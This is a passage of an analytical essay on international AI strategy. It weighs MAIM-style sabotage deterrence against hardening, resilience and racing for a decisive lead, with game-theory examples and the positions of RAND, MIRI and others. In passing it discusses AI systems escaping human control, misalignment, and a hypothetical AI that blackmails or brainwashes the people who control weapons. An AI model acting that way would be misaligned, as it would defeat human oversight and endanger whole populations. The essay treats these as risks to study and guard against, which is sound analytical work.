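These reasons matter more to the state that is behind. A leader that expects to win safely gives up more by staying open to sabotage, as in the earlier example of unequal rivals. MAIM therefore needs a way to make the leader comply, and Khoja suggests that some of the conditions can be met without consent. A state could threaten to sabotage any rival that began building a large underground data centre. The threat need not be very reliable, since in the sabotage game a one-in-four chance of stopping the work in time was enough to remove the gain from hardening alone.

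The threat does have to be worth carrying out, and the same game gives a rough test. Suppose again that hardened projects survive 90% of the time and that the risk of losing control is 10%, and that the rival has now started to dig. If a state waits until the tunnel is finished, its best response is to harden as well, which leaves both sides at −6.45. Attacking the half-built site might return both to mutual exposure, worth 0. With an even chance of success, the attack is worth about 3.2 on average. A war as bad as loss of control would mean a loss of 50, so the attack makes sense only if the risk of such a war is below about 6%. For a milder intervention with a one in ten chance of working, the limit is about 1.3%. A covert cyberattack could plausibly meet either limit, but a missile strike on a nuclear power's territory probably could not.

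Hendrycks and Khoja also expect that if a state fortifies its projects and dismisses demands to negotiate, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" that it is belligerent and can justify harsher steps. Glaser's argument about motives counts against this. A peaceful government might fortify to keep out thieves or because it feared attack, and that fear might also make it distrust the talks. Treating hardening as a hostile act makes more sense once states have agreed not to harden. If the agreement allowed enough security against criminals and gave each side a view of the other's work, a peaceful state would have little reason to break it, so a secret tunnel would be much stronger evidence of hostility.

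Governments can also protect their projects without building anything, by threatening all-out retaliation against anyone who sabotages them. Khoja calls this "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilising. Wildeford and Delaney describe it as a real option for Washington, which could commit itself to massive retaliation while fortifying its data centres and concealing its progress. They call the strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines, and it would preserve the chance of outright victory. An agreement to stay vulnerable would have to rule out such threats as well as tunnels, but inspectors cannot check how a president would respond to an attack.

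Cheaper training could end mutual vulnerability without anyone choosing to end it. One reader of Delaney's essay calculated that if efficiency keeps improving about threefold each year, a training run that costs a billion dollars will cost about $4 million five years later. A government could hide a project of that size almost anywhere. If a dash only requires reaching some fixed level of ability that can start an intelligence recursion, small secret projects will eventually be enough. But if it requires outpacing the largest projects in the world, the contenders will still need sites too big to hide.

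### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work. They argue that MAIM lacks four of them (a clear trigger, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and that the other three are in doubt. Khoja replies to most of these objections in a comment and in a later essay with Hendrycks.

| What makes MAD work | Why AI may be different | The reply |
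|---|---|---|
| Everyone recognises a nuclear attack | AI improves gradually, with no single moment to react to | An intelligence recursion is a recognisable step, and vague threats can also deter |
| States can see missiles coming | A state could hide its data centres, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI system can do | The important sites are few and visible today, and states can agree to keep them so |
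| States know who attacked them | AI could disguise the attacker | The prospect of sabotage deters even if the target never learns who did it |
| Enough weapons survive a first strike | A state might be unable to respond after an AI attack | Sabotaging one side's project does not stop that side from sabotaging the other's |
| Retaliation almost always succeeds | The owner could rebuild a damaged project or move it | Delay and expense can still discourage a dash |
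| Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves | An AI system might escape human control | That danger gives rivals another reason to intervene |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms yet | Norms adapt, and MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

The replies on attribution and surviving a first strike are convincing, because both matter for retaliation, which MAIM does not depend on. A state sabotages a project to stop it, just as it might sabotage a nuclear weapons programme before a bomb is built. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison explains the logic but makes MAIM look more likely to work than it is, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do.

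Covert sabotage also carries a risk that the reply on attribution does not address. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win, which is one way wars start. A state that wants its sabotage to discourage its rival therefore has some reason to let the rival discover it.

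Khoja concedes that poor visibility and doubts about whether sabotage works make MAIM less stable than MAD. Neither seemed urgent in early 2025, when security was weak and there were few leading data centres, but Khoja accepts that states will eventually have to deal with both.

### Where to draw the line

MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions that it thinks any successful deterrence must meet:

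- A rival cannot take the forbidden action without crossing a red line, a threshold that triggers a response.
- The deterring state can detect when a rival crosses the line.
- The deterring state can explain clearly where the line is.
- The rival believes that the deterring state is able to carry out its threat.
- The rival believes that it is willing to.
- The threatened cost is greater than what the rival would gain.
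- The rival takes costs and benefits into account when it decides.

MIRI has the most trouble with the conditions about the red line. Hendrycks proposed drawing it at an intelligence recursion, which would probably take months and be visible from outside. MIRI replies that this is the last possible moment to act. A company that already uses AI to write software could turn the same systems to AI research very quickly, and a recursion might be over in days or weeks. Moving the line earlier is difficult because a model trained to be a better programmer is likely to be a better AI researcher too. Developers also cannot predict how good it will be, and they can improve it a good deal after training ends. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, which is the subject of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

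Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They add that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But such an attack would do sudden damage that everyone would notice, whereas research would be automated gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the role that AI coding agents now play. If so, a state that waits for a recognisable step may find that its rival has already gone most of the way to automated research.

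MIRI also argues that the case for transparency is circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But to make that threat, the state has to know when its rival has crossed the line, which may be impossible without inspections. MIRI thinks states could avoid this problem only by threatening something other than the suspect project, such as other AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. States have reason to resist such blackmail, and MIRI knows of no precedent for it. Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer the circularity objection by noting that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it. That would be enough to begin the process, provided spies can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

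MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power needed for the most capable systems. Both are easier to see from outside. But deterrence would then hold back advanced AI in general, including the medical and economic uses that MAIM is meant to leave alone.

### Stopping a project or only delaying it

MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than slow a determined state down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI also draws on tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments involved. Players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's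 projects, which usually slowed both but never halted development altogether, even with physical strikes. The sample is small, and the players' beliefs about technology shaped the results.

A reader of Hendrycks's post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argued that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that there are dozens of major data centre sites. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that human saboteurs will matter less as AI systems take over more of the work and check it for errors.

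Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, raise a problem that would remain even if sabotage worked perfectly. A threat deters when giving in is better than defying it. Under MAIM, a state loses its project whether it gives in or defies the threat, so it might as well continue.

In the sabotage game, where a failed dash carried a penalty of 5, hardening alone was worthwhile once a project had a 67% chance of surviving. With the same 10% risk of losing control, that threshold drops to 25% if failure carries no penalty beyond the money spent on hardening, and rises to 79% if the penalty is 10. MAIM therefore depends on both a high chance of failure and a large penalty for it.

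Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state that fails to end up worse off, because it would have spent heavily on hardening, faced increasing pressure from its rivals, and shown them that it was dangerous. They also argue that sabotage is useful even against a state that cannot be deterred, since it slows the state's rush to develop AI and steers it away from the riskiest methods. MIRI had already argued that if destroying the project is not enough, MAIM has to rely on punishment, which is more likely to end in war.

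Delay could still be useful. A few months might allow a close follower to catch up. Stealing the rival's model might do the same without damaging anything, and Khoja counts such theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. If a recursion has already begun, however, a few months could be too short, so delay is most useful to a state that acts early, before it can be sure that its rival is making a dash.

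### Would a state carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney consider credibility the biggest problem. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader considering sabotage would have to weigh a possible American superintelligence against a possible nuclear war, and might accept the superintelligence. A missile attack would be riskier still because, as Delaney notes, China's long-range missiles apparently cannot deliver a strike that Americans would know to be non-nuclear.

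Governments would also have to act on a theory, when almost everyone regards training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Mowshowitz argues that MAIM works only if a state racing to build superintelligence believes that its rivals take superintelligence seriously and will attack, and that the attack will either succeed or lead to total war. States have often been right to doubt such threats. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it judged correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and a nuclear bomb is much easier to recognise than a superintelligence in development.

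The escalation ladder is the best reply. Nobody has to believe at the start that China would fire missiles, because smaller attacks would show how far it was prepared to go. But the small attacks most likely to happen are also the least likely to stop a project, and a rival could tolerate them.

Rehman and colleagues worry about the opposite error, in which a state attacks too soon because its intelligence is poor. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would carry this risk, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and talks would reduce it. They are right that MAIM does not create the fear that could prompt such an attack, but its advice against hardening projects makes a mistaken attack easier. Staying exposed is therefore safer than hardening only if the inspections are good enough to prevent most false alarms.

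The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply that description to the bid for dominance and see sabotage as self-defence. The disagreement matters because third countries, and voters at home, would have to decide which side to support after an attack. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes a game called Breakwater, which researchers have since begun using to study when competitors would turn to cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down.

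### How likely is it?

Delaney estimates the forecast's probability, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. There is a 70% chance, in Delaney's view, that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months. If that happened, Delaney gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%.

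The 25% is the chance that this chain of events slows AI development by at least six months, and perhaps by much longer. Delaney treats whether deterrence would last as a separate question, which depends on whether each side can verify that the other is not preparing to race ahead in secret.

Readers of the essay disagreed in both directions. One put the three figures at about 90%, 95% and 70%, or 60% overall, but only for milder forms of sabotage, and gave a 20% chance that China would go as far as direct strikes. This reader expected the arrangement to delay superintelligence by a few years at most, until training became too cheap to monitor or security too good to break. Another thought 70% much too high for the first step, because China's leaders would find the danger outlandish and their own technology companies would assure them that they were keeping up.

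Some evidence on the first step has appeared since. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. This makes it less likely that Beijing is indifferent, but it falls well short of the fear in Delaney's first step, since a government can worry about hackers in its power grid without expecting to lose its sovereignty.

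Whether a higher figure would be good news depends on what would happen otherwise. Delaney compares a joint slowdown under threat of sabotage with an American race that China does nothing to stop, and with a confrontation that turns nuclear. A slowdown gives researchers more time to make superintelligence safe, but it means sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks a rushed superintelligence would almost certainly escape control may accept some danger of war to prevent it, while someone who thinks the control problem is nearly solved will not. The RAND critics put more weight on the danger of war, and they have since proposed other ways to achieve stability. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends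 making the AI industry harder to disrupt, which is close to the reverse of what MAIM recommends.

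## Protecting first

A government that doubts its rival's restraint can protect itself. Protection needs no treaty or inspectors, and it helps even if the government has misread its rival. It is also useful for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), notes that in a war over Taiwan either power might attack the other's AI industry, whatever started the war. Under MAIM, AI projects would stay open to sabotage, so states would have to give up protection they would want anyway.

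Mueller adds that even a willing government might find it hard to make the American AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure China, because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and is mostly privately owned.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr set out a plan for protecting first in early 2026 and called it Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements.

The United States and China would show restraint and reassure each other by formally promising not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington could write the promise into its official doctrine and open its policy to scrutiny. Mazarr thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, but expects them to support further steps, such as joint work against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others.

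Intelligence means learning as much as possible about AI work in China and elsewhere, spotting AI systems that are escaping control, and tracing attacks to their source. Mazarr expects this to matter more than reporting on foreign militaries as AI advances.

Keeping pace means investing enough in AI to never fall decisively behind, because a state that fears defeat may do something desperate. This includes investing in the spread of AI through the economy as well as in the best models.

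This approach centres on resilience. The United States would disperse, conceal, harden and duplicate parts of its AI industry so that no single attack could cripple it. It would also protect society more broadly, with much stronger cybersecurity, better disaster recovery, and practice at running essential services when systems are damaged. RAND has since argued that the ability to manage AI accidents and misuse could itself become a source of national advantage.

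Defence and cooperation support each other in this plan. A state that relies on its own protection risks little by promising not to attack, and it loses less if its rival breaks the same promise. This is consistent with Jervis's rule that states cooperate best when they can survive being cheated.

### Forces that survive

Mazarr's main historical argument is that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". The nuclear peace depended on weapons that would survive an attack, whereas MAIM depends on AI projects that would not. MAIM also gives states a reason to rush, since a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks may be able to prevent the attack.

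Hendrycks and Khoja answer such comparisons by saying that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. This does not help here, because a standing threat to strike first would still make both sides nervous.

The analogy leaves open what has to survive with AI. One candidate is the nuclear force itself. In the same collection as Mueller, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state invade or dominate a rival with well-prepared nuclear weapons. A disarming strike would have to work the first time, with an enormous number of parts that nobody could test together. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose some of its moves by tossing a coin, which even a very advanced AI could not predict without the necessary information. If missiles stopped getting through, a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance, much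 as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Fearon concludes that reaching advanced AI first would not bring an advantage worth a frantic arms race or a preventive attack. Fearon admits a gap in the argument, since nobody knows what to do about an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. Rendall and colleagues object more generally that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. And a deterrent made of bombs hidden in foreign cities would be frightening to live with, even if it worked.

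The other candidate for protection is the AI industry. A data centre that survives an attack lets the state keep up with its rival and defend its networks, though it cannot destroy a city in retaliation. Mazarr wants both to survive, and wants the state to be able to retaliate in many different ways.

In the sabotage game, protecting AI projects makes a dash more attractive, while protecting nuclear forces and society makes it less attractive. At a 10% risk of losing control, a dash by one state alone stops being worthwhile once the prize falls from 10 to about 6.7, however well tunnels protect its project. Protecting data centres creates a prisoner's dilemma if Fearon is wrong, but if he is right, leaders who understood the point could let both sides protect them without creating one.

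Resilience can also make gambling more attractive. Suppose better hospitals, networks and emergency services reduced the harm from losing control from 50 to 20, while halving the prize to 5. A perfectly protected dash would then be worthwhile at any risk of losing control below 16%, compared with 15% at the original values. Defeat and accident would both be less harmful, but the temptation to dash would be about the same as before.

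### Can anyone win suddenly?

Resilient Equilibrium makes sense only if neither side can leap to dominance. Mazarr expects AI progress to come in many small steps with no obvious threshold. Mazarr also expects it to be uneven, because fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for raw intelligence to master quickly, and diverse, because superintelligence will probably need training methods beyond those used for the language models of early 2026.

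Gradual progress can still alarm a state, because progress without a threshold can be fast, and states fear the size of a rival's lead. Amodei's account of a drastic speed-up in 2026 counts against a slow transition. So does the view of Rendall and colleagues that AI research may already be in the early stages of accelerating itself.

Mazarr is more convincing about how long new ideas take to change the balance of power, since someone has to check a scientific discovery and manufacture a new product. Fearon makes the same point about weapons: a brilliant plan for a swarm of drones still needs factories, trained units and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. Cyberattack is the worrying exception, because software doesn't need a factory.

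Uneven progress makes complete superiority unlikely, but a state does not need it if it happens to lead in the one field that would let it disable its rival. Diversity matters least, because its main role in the argument is to make progress more uneven.

Mazarr expects a long series of separate dangers, such as AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure and AI systems that cause harm on their own, and has warned that the first might come within months. The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the Chinese security minister's warning about infrastructure both fit that forecast well. Resilience is a better response to such dangers than threatening to bomb data centres.

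Mazarr accepts that beliefs matter as much as facts, and that a single profound threshold would change his assessment. He hopes leaders will see how gradual and uneven progress is and stay calm. But European governments before 1914 misread plenty of evidence about their own weapons.

Protection also does little to slow either side down. Both keep investing to avoid falling behind, and Frelinger and Mueller say their similar strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it. Mazarr includes work on controlling AI under resilience, but Rendall and colleagues think people could not regain control of a hostile superintelligence and would have to stop it earlier. On that view, resilience helps with the weaker systems that come first but fails against the most dangerous one.

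### Harden, conceal and retaliate

A state can also protect itself without promising anything. Wildeford and Delaney describe, but do not endorse, a strategy of fortifying, hiding and threatening massive retaliation. Fortifying makes an attack likely to fail, hiding makes it hard to aim or time, and retaliation harms the attacker even if the attack succeeds.

Mueller's chapter explains the strengths and limits of each kind of protection. The state must spend money on hardening and accept slower research before any attack occurs. An attacker looks for the weakest point, so a partial defence may be worth little. Denial also works badly when attacks are cheap, because a cyberattack that costs almost nothing is worth trying even if it will probably fail.

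Retaliation can cover some of these gaps. A nuclear threat works even if the enemy thinks it will probably not be carried out, because the possible loss is so large. But nobody would expect a nuclear response to a minor act of sabotage, and the smallest attacks are also the easiest to deny. Striking back only at the rival's AI industry might not be enough either, because a state that is losing the race might be willing to sacrifice its own projects to destroy the leader's.

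A government could make its threats more believable by placing data centres near towns, against MAIM's advice to build them at remote sites. Better tools for tracing attacks would strengthen retaliation without threatening anyone, and Mueller regards them as plainly desirable.

Concealment has the weakest case. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to risk war if its rival were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, so hiding one might prevent an attack, but only if it stayed secret. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* notes that Chinese hackers, in the operation known as Volt Typhoon, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before they were discovered in 2023. A government may believe its progress is hidden when its rival already knows, or the rival may discover it during a crisis.

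The same essay warns that a state confident of winning could be in more danger than an unsure one, because its rival might reach the same conclusion and turn to extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones. A strategy designed to preserve the chance of victory therefore becomes more dangerous as it succeeds.

### Panic and early attack

Hendrycks and Khoja make the main objection to both versions of protecting first, arguing that "an opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence" would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. A state that can no longer see its rival's work has to guess at it, and may strike while it still can. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They add that fear of a first strike can make governments quick to attack in a crisis, even when the fear is unjustified.

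The objection is strong when states combine hardening with concealment. In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Kreps argues that the greatest danger on the way to advanced AI is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Concealment lengthens that period.

Mazarr makes a good reply, that a state panics when it is both ignorant and vulnerable, and that Resilient Equilibrium is meant to remedy both. Better intelligence and public commitments would reduce the ignorance. Resilience would let a state wait, because it would expect to survive whatever its rival was preparing. A nervous government would also find little it could usefully attack, since Mazarr thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. MAIM also carries a risk of a mistaken attack.

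The reply is weaker if the most advanced work happens at two or three sites, because an attacker could then stop a dash without hitting hundreds. Mazarr's advice to hide parts of the AI industry also conflicts with the aims of reassurance and intelligence, since if both countries followed it, each would be hiding what the other most needed to know. A state could disclose what its sites are doing and how much computing power they hold while concealing their internal layout and defences, but Mazarr does not say which details to disclose and which to hide.

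The most serious weakness is inequality. Mutual confidence requires both countries to keep pace, but the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and has received far more of the world's computing power. China might fall behind while the United States puts its own projects beyond China's reach. Mueller notes that Japan launched a disastrous war in 1941 because the alternative seemed intolerable. A promise not to attack China's data centres would do little to reassure a Chinese government that feared an American superintelligence, and Mueller expects foreign audiences to believe actions over words when the two conflict.

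### Telling protection from preparation

Delaney lists policies for people who prefer an American race over MAIM, starting with hardening data centres and training AI across many sites. Mazarr recommends much the same measures for the sake of stability. A Chinese analyst watching the construction could not easily tell whether Washington was trying to win a race or keep the situation stable.

How alarming hardening looks depends partly on how common it is among peaceful states. In another example with invented numbers, a government initially sees a 10% chance that its rival plans a dash, and any state planning one is certain to harden. The government then learns that its rival is digging. Attacking the unfinished site has an even chance of working, as in the earlier example, but gains nothing if the rival is not planning a dash.

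| Chance that a peaceful state would harden | Chance that the digging means a dash | Highest risk of catastrophic war worth taking to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 36% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 11% | 0.7% |

An agreement not to harden would put the rivals near the top row. Digging would be rare, so the other side would see it as a strong warning and be highly tempted to attack. Resilient Equilibrium would put them near the bottom. Everyone would harden, so digging would cause little panic, but a state preparing a dash could hide its digging among everyone else's.

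Even in the bottom row, where its rival is no more likely to dash than before, the government has reason to worry because a dash would now be harder to stop. Mueller is right that most measures to protect an AI industry provide little offensive power compared with ordinary weapons, but the rival fears what the protected industry might produce.

Some protections would help a dash much more than others.

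| Measure | What it protects | How much it would help a dash |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting nuclear command systems from outside networks | The ability to retaliate | Slightly, by discouraging an all-out response |
| Strengthening power grids and hospitals | The population | Slightly |
| Tracing the source of attacks | The credibility of retaliation | Slightly |
| Securing AI models against theft | Companies, and the public if criminals want the models | Considerably, by preserving a lead |
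| Spreading AI services over spare data centres | The economy | Considerably, if the sites can also train new models |
| Burying the largest training sites | The most advanced projects | Greatly |
| Hiding what those sites are doing | The most advanced projects | Greatly, by depriving rivals of warning |

AI Prospects argues that verifiably defensive systems can escape the security dilemma, but expects them to arrive late. It predicts that provably secure software will come first, then ways to show a rival selected facts without revealing everything, then much greater manufacturing capacity, and finally large-scale deployment of verifiably defensive systems. If that order is right, states will be able to secure their networks before they can prove to rivals what is happening inside them.

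Mueller writes that a state "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". The table suggests a compromise. A government could start by protecting what is at the top and leave the largest training sites until last, keeping them visible in the meantime. Its rival would see it become harder to conquer well before it became impossible to stop. American companies have the opposite incentive, because they would want to protect their newest models, their most valuable property, first.

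## Racing for a decisive lead

A government that wants to win the race would agree with the companies that the newest models need protecting first, because theft would give away the lead. Supporters of racing expect AI to give one country a decisive strategic advantage, and they do not believe a rival would hold back. They therefore consider it reckless to leave projects exposed, and they think resilience without a lead would only delay defeat.

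### The breakout argument

Aschenbrenner made the first influential case for racing in 2024, in the "The Free World Must Prevail" chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that two governments would agree to a pause only if both took superintelligence seriously, but that they would then also see that a few months' lead might permanently settle the balance of power. Each would be tempted to start a secret crash programme and would fear that the other already had. Aschenbrenner calls this "breakout" and thinks it is too easy for any treaty to survive a close race.

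The worry is that a pause in AI would resemble a world without nuclear weapons. Such a world would be less stable than one with large arsenals, because the first state to rebuild a few weapons could threaten everyone else. When Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have gained a decisive advantage by secretly building more. Aschenbrenner also cites the naval limits of the 1920s as a case of disarmament that made a fast-changing situation more dangerous, although Jervis treated them as a sound bargain while both sides were content.

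Hunter Ash put the point more bluntly in 2026, in a post quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. A state can build a nuclear weapon and never fire it, so its rival can still retaliate. Ash argues that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a state that kept the agreement could not retaliate. Supporters of MAIM would answer that sabotage has to come before the project is finished. In the sabotage game, a one-in-three chance of timely detection was enough to make breakout not worthwhile when the risk of losing control was 10%. The breakout argument therefore works only if the crash programme is secret as well as fast.

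Aschenbrenner's alternative is a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years for the United States and its allies. A lead that long would let the Americans spend six months on safety checks and still finish first, whereas with a two-month lead they would rush through the most dangerous stage of development. Once China could see that it would lose, Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on the technology's spread.

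Aschenbrenner concedes that everyone else will have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters before its lead becomes permanent. China would receive this offer at about that time, and accepting it would mean relying on a promise that nobody could enforce afterwards.

### Who wants to race in 2026

The view has powerful supporters in Washington. President Trump said in September that the race with China will have a winner and a loser, with no second place, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI* quotes his version of the breakout argument, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

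Companies tend to want a lead without an all-out race. Anthropic published a paper in 2026 that calls for democracies to establish a "commanding lead" by 2028. It recommends tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The stated purpose is to avoid a neck-and-neck race. Amodei later proposed slowing down, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

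Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, made a Chinese version of the argument when he said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". Gao does not speak for the government, but his remark shows how two countries can race while each says it only wants to stop the other from winning.

### RAND's equilibrium model

In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but sabotage is each country's better choice whatever the other does, so both sabotage.

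The following growth figures are invented to show how this can happen.

| | B cooperates | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A sabotages | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Root's opening game, sabotage always raises a country's payoff by 1, because it slows a competitor, but it lowers the competitor's payoff by more. Both countries therefore routinely sabotage each other, and both end up worse off than if neither did. Under MAIM, by contrast, states would hold sabotage in reserve.

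Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce. They increase both the reward for getting ahead and the fear of falling behind. In the invented example, they might raise the payoff for sabotaging a cooperative rival from 5 to 12.

The next addition is repetition, which usually helps cooperation. If one act of sabotage ends cooperation for good, a country with the original payoffs gains 1 by cheating and then loses 3 in every later round. Cooperating is then worthwhile if each round has at least a 25% chance of being followed by another. With wonder weapons, that chance must be at least 73%. Root finds, however, that repetition makes the competition worse. A plausible reason is that a race with a permanent winner leaves few later rounds for punishment.

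RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* supports this explanation. In its model, rivals choose in each period whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret, and the game ends when AGI arrives. The closer AGI seems, the less time remains to punish cheating, so the threat of punishment weakens. The model formalizes the breakout argument but also limits it, because rivals are much less tempted to break an agreement made early, while both still expect AGI to be far off.

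Root's third addition, the option to strike first, also makes the situation less stable. If a country would lose 8 from a rival's wonder weapon and 3 from a strike that was sure to prevent it, striking is the better choice once the country thinks its rival has more than a 37.5% chance of success. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives it a reason to strike sooner.

Only the last version of the model offers a way out of the race. Root adds dangers that accumulate as the race goes on and could create the conditions for cooperation. They include misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its builders did not intend. Governments can easily ignore a small annual risk, but a 3% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 46% over twenty years.

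*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. In its model, the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a player delays or deploys AGI, because a player who expects the rival to deploy faces the disaster either way and can affect only who gets the prize. A worse catastrophe does, however, turn more of the players' choices into bad bets. The paper calls the conditions under which players make such bets the "suicide region".

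The two results differ in whether one side's restraint makes anyone safer. In the sabotage game, with hardened projects that survive sabotage 90% of the time and a 10% risk of losing control, a state whose rival is already dashing faces a 9% chance of catastrophe if it holds back and 9.9% if it joins in. If both hold back, the chance is zero. Fear of catastrophe therefore gives the two states a good reason to stop together, but gives neither much reason to stop alone.

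### Cutting safety for speed

Racing can also make each project more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) shows how, using an early model in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a given skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 for how much it hates to lose.

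If the teams know one another's skill, the leader picks the highest level of safety at which the second team would rather lose than take the risks needed to overtake it. That level equals the leader's advantage in skill divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. When enmity is 1, an advantage of 0.5 gives the leader a 50% chance of building a safe AI, and an advantage of 0.1 gives it only a 10% chance.

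The formula supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a wide lead allows more safety. It also suggests that halving the enmity would improve safety as much as doubling the lead. If enmity fell to 0.5, a leader with an advantage of 0.5 could be completely safe. A government that describes defeat as the end of everything raises enmity.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that the early model leaves out why teams invest in the race. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Both tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the added risk. If the added risk outweighs that advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so the countries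 can choose their pace but cannot choose to stop.

Rivalry between companies has a similar effect. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which each new competitor leads every firm to spend a larger share of its resources on speed. Firms may race even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, for the same reason states do in the suicide region. But if one firm can credibly commit to a slower, safer pace, its competitors should slow down too.

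Whether a national leader could do the same is less clear. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute with an outcome called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to catch up. In that model, the way to end Subversion is to make the laggard more afraid of catastrophe, and cutting off its chips does not help. Using a lead to work on safety might therefore erase it faster than Aschenbrenner expects.

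The lead may also be too short to begin with. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and that the American lead is much shorter than that. ChinaTalk estimates the lead at six or seven months, about a quarter of the two years that Aschenbrenner wanted.

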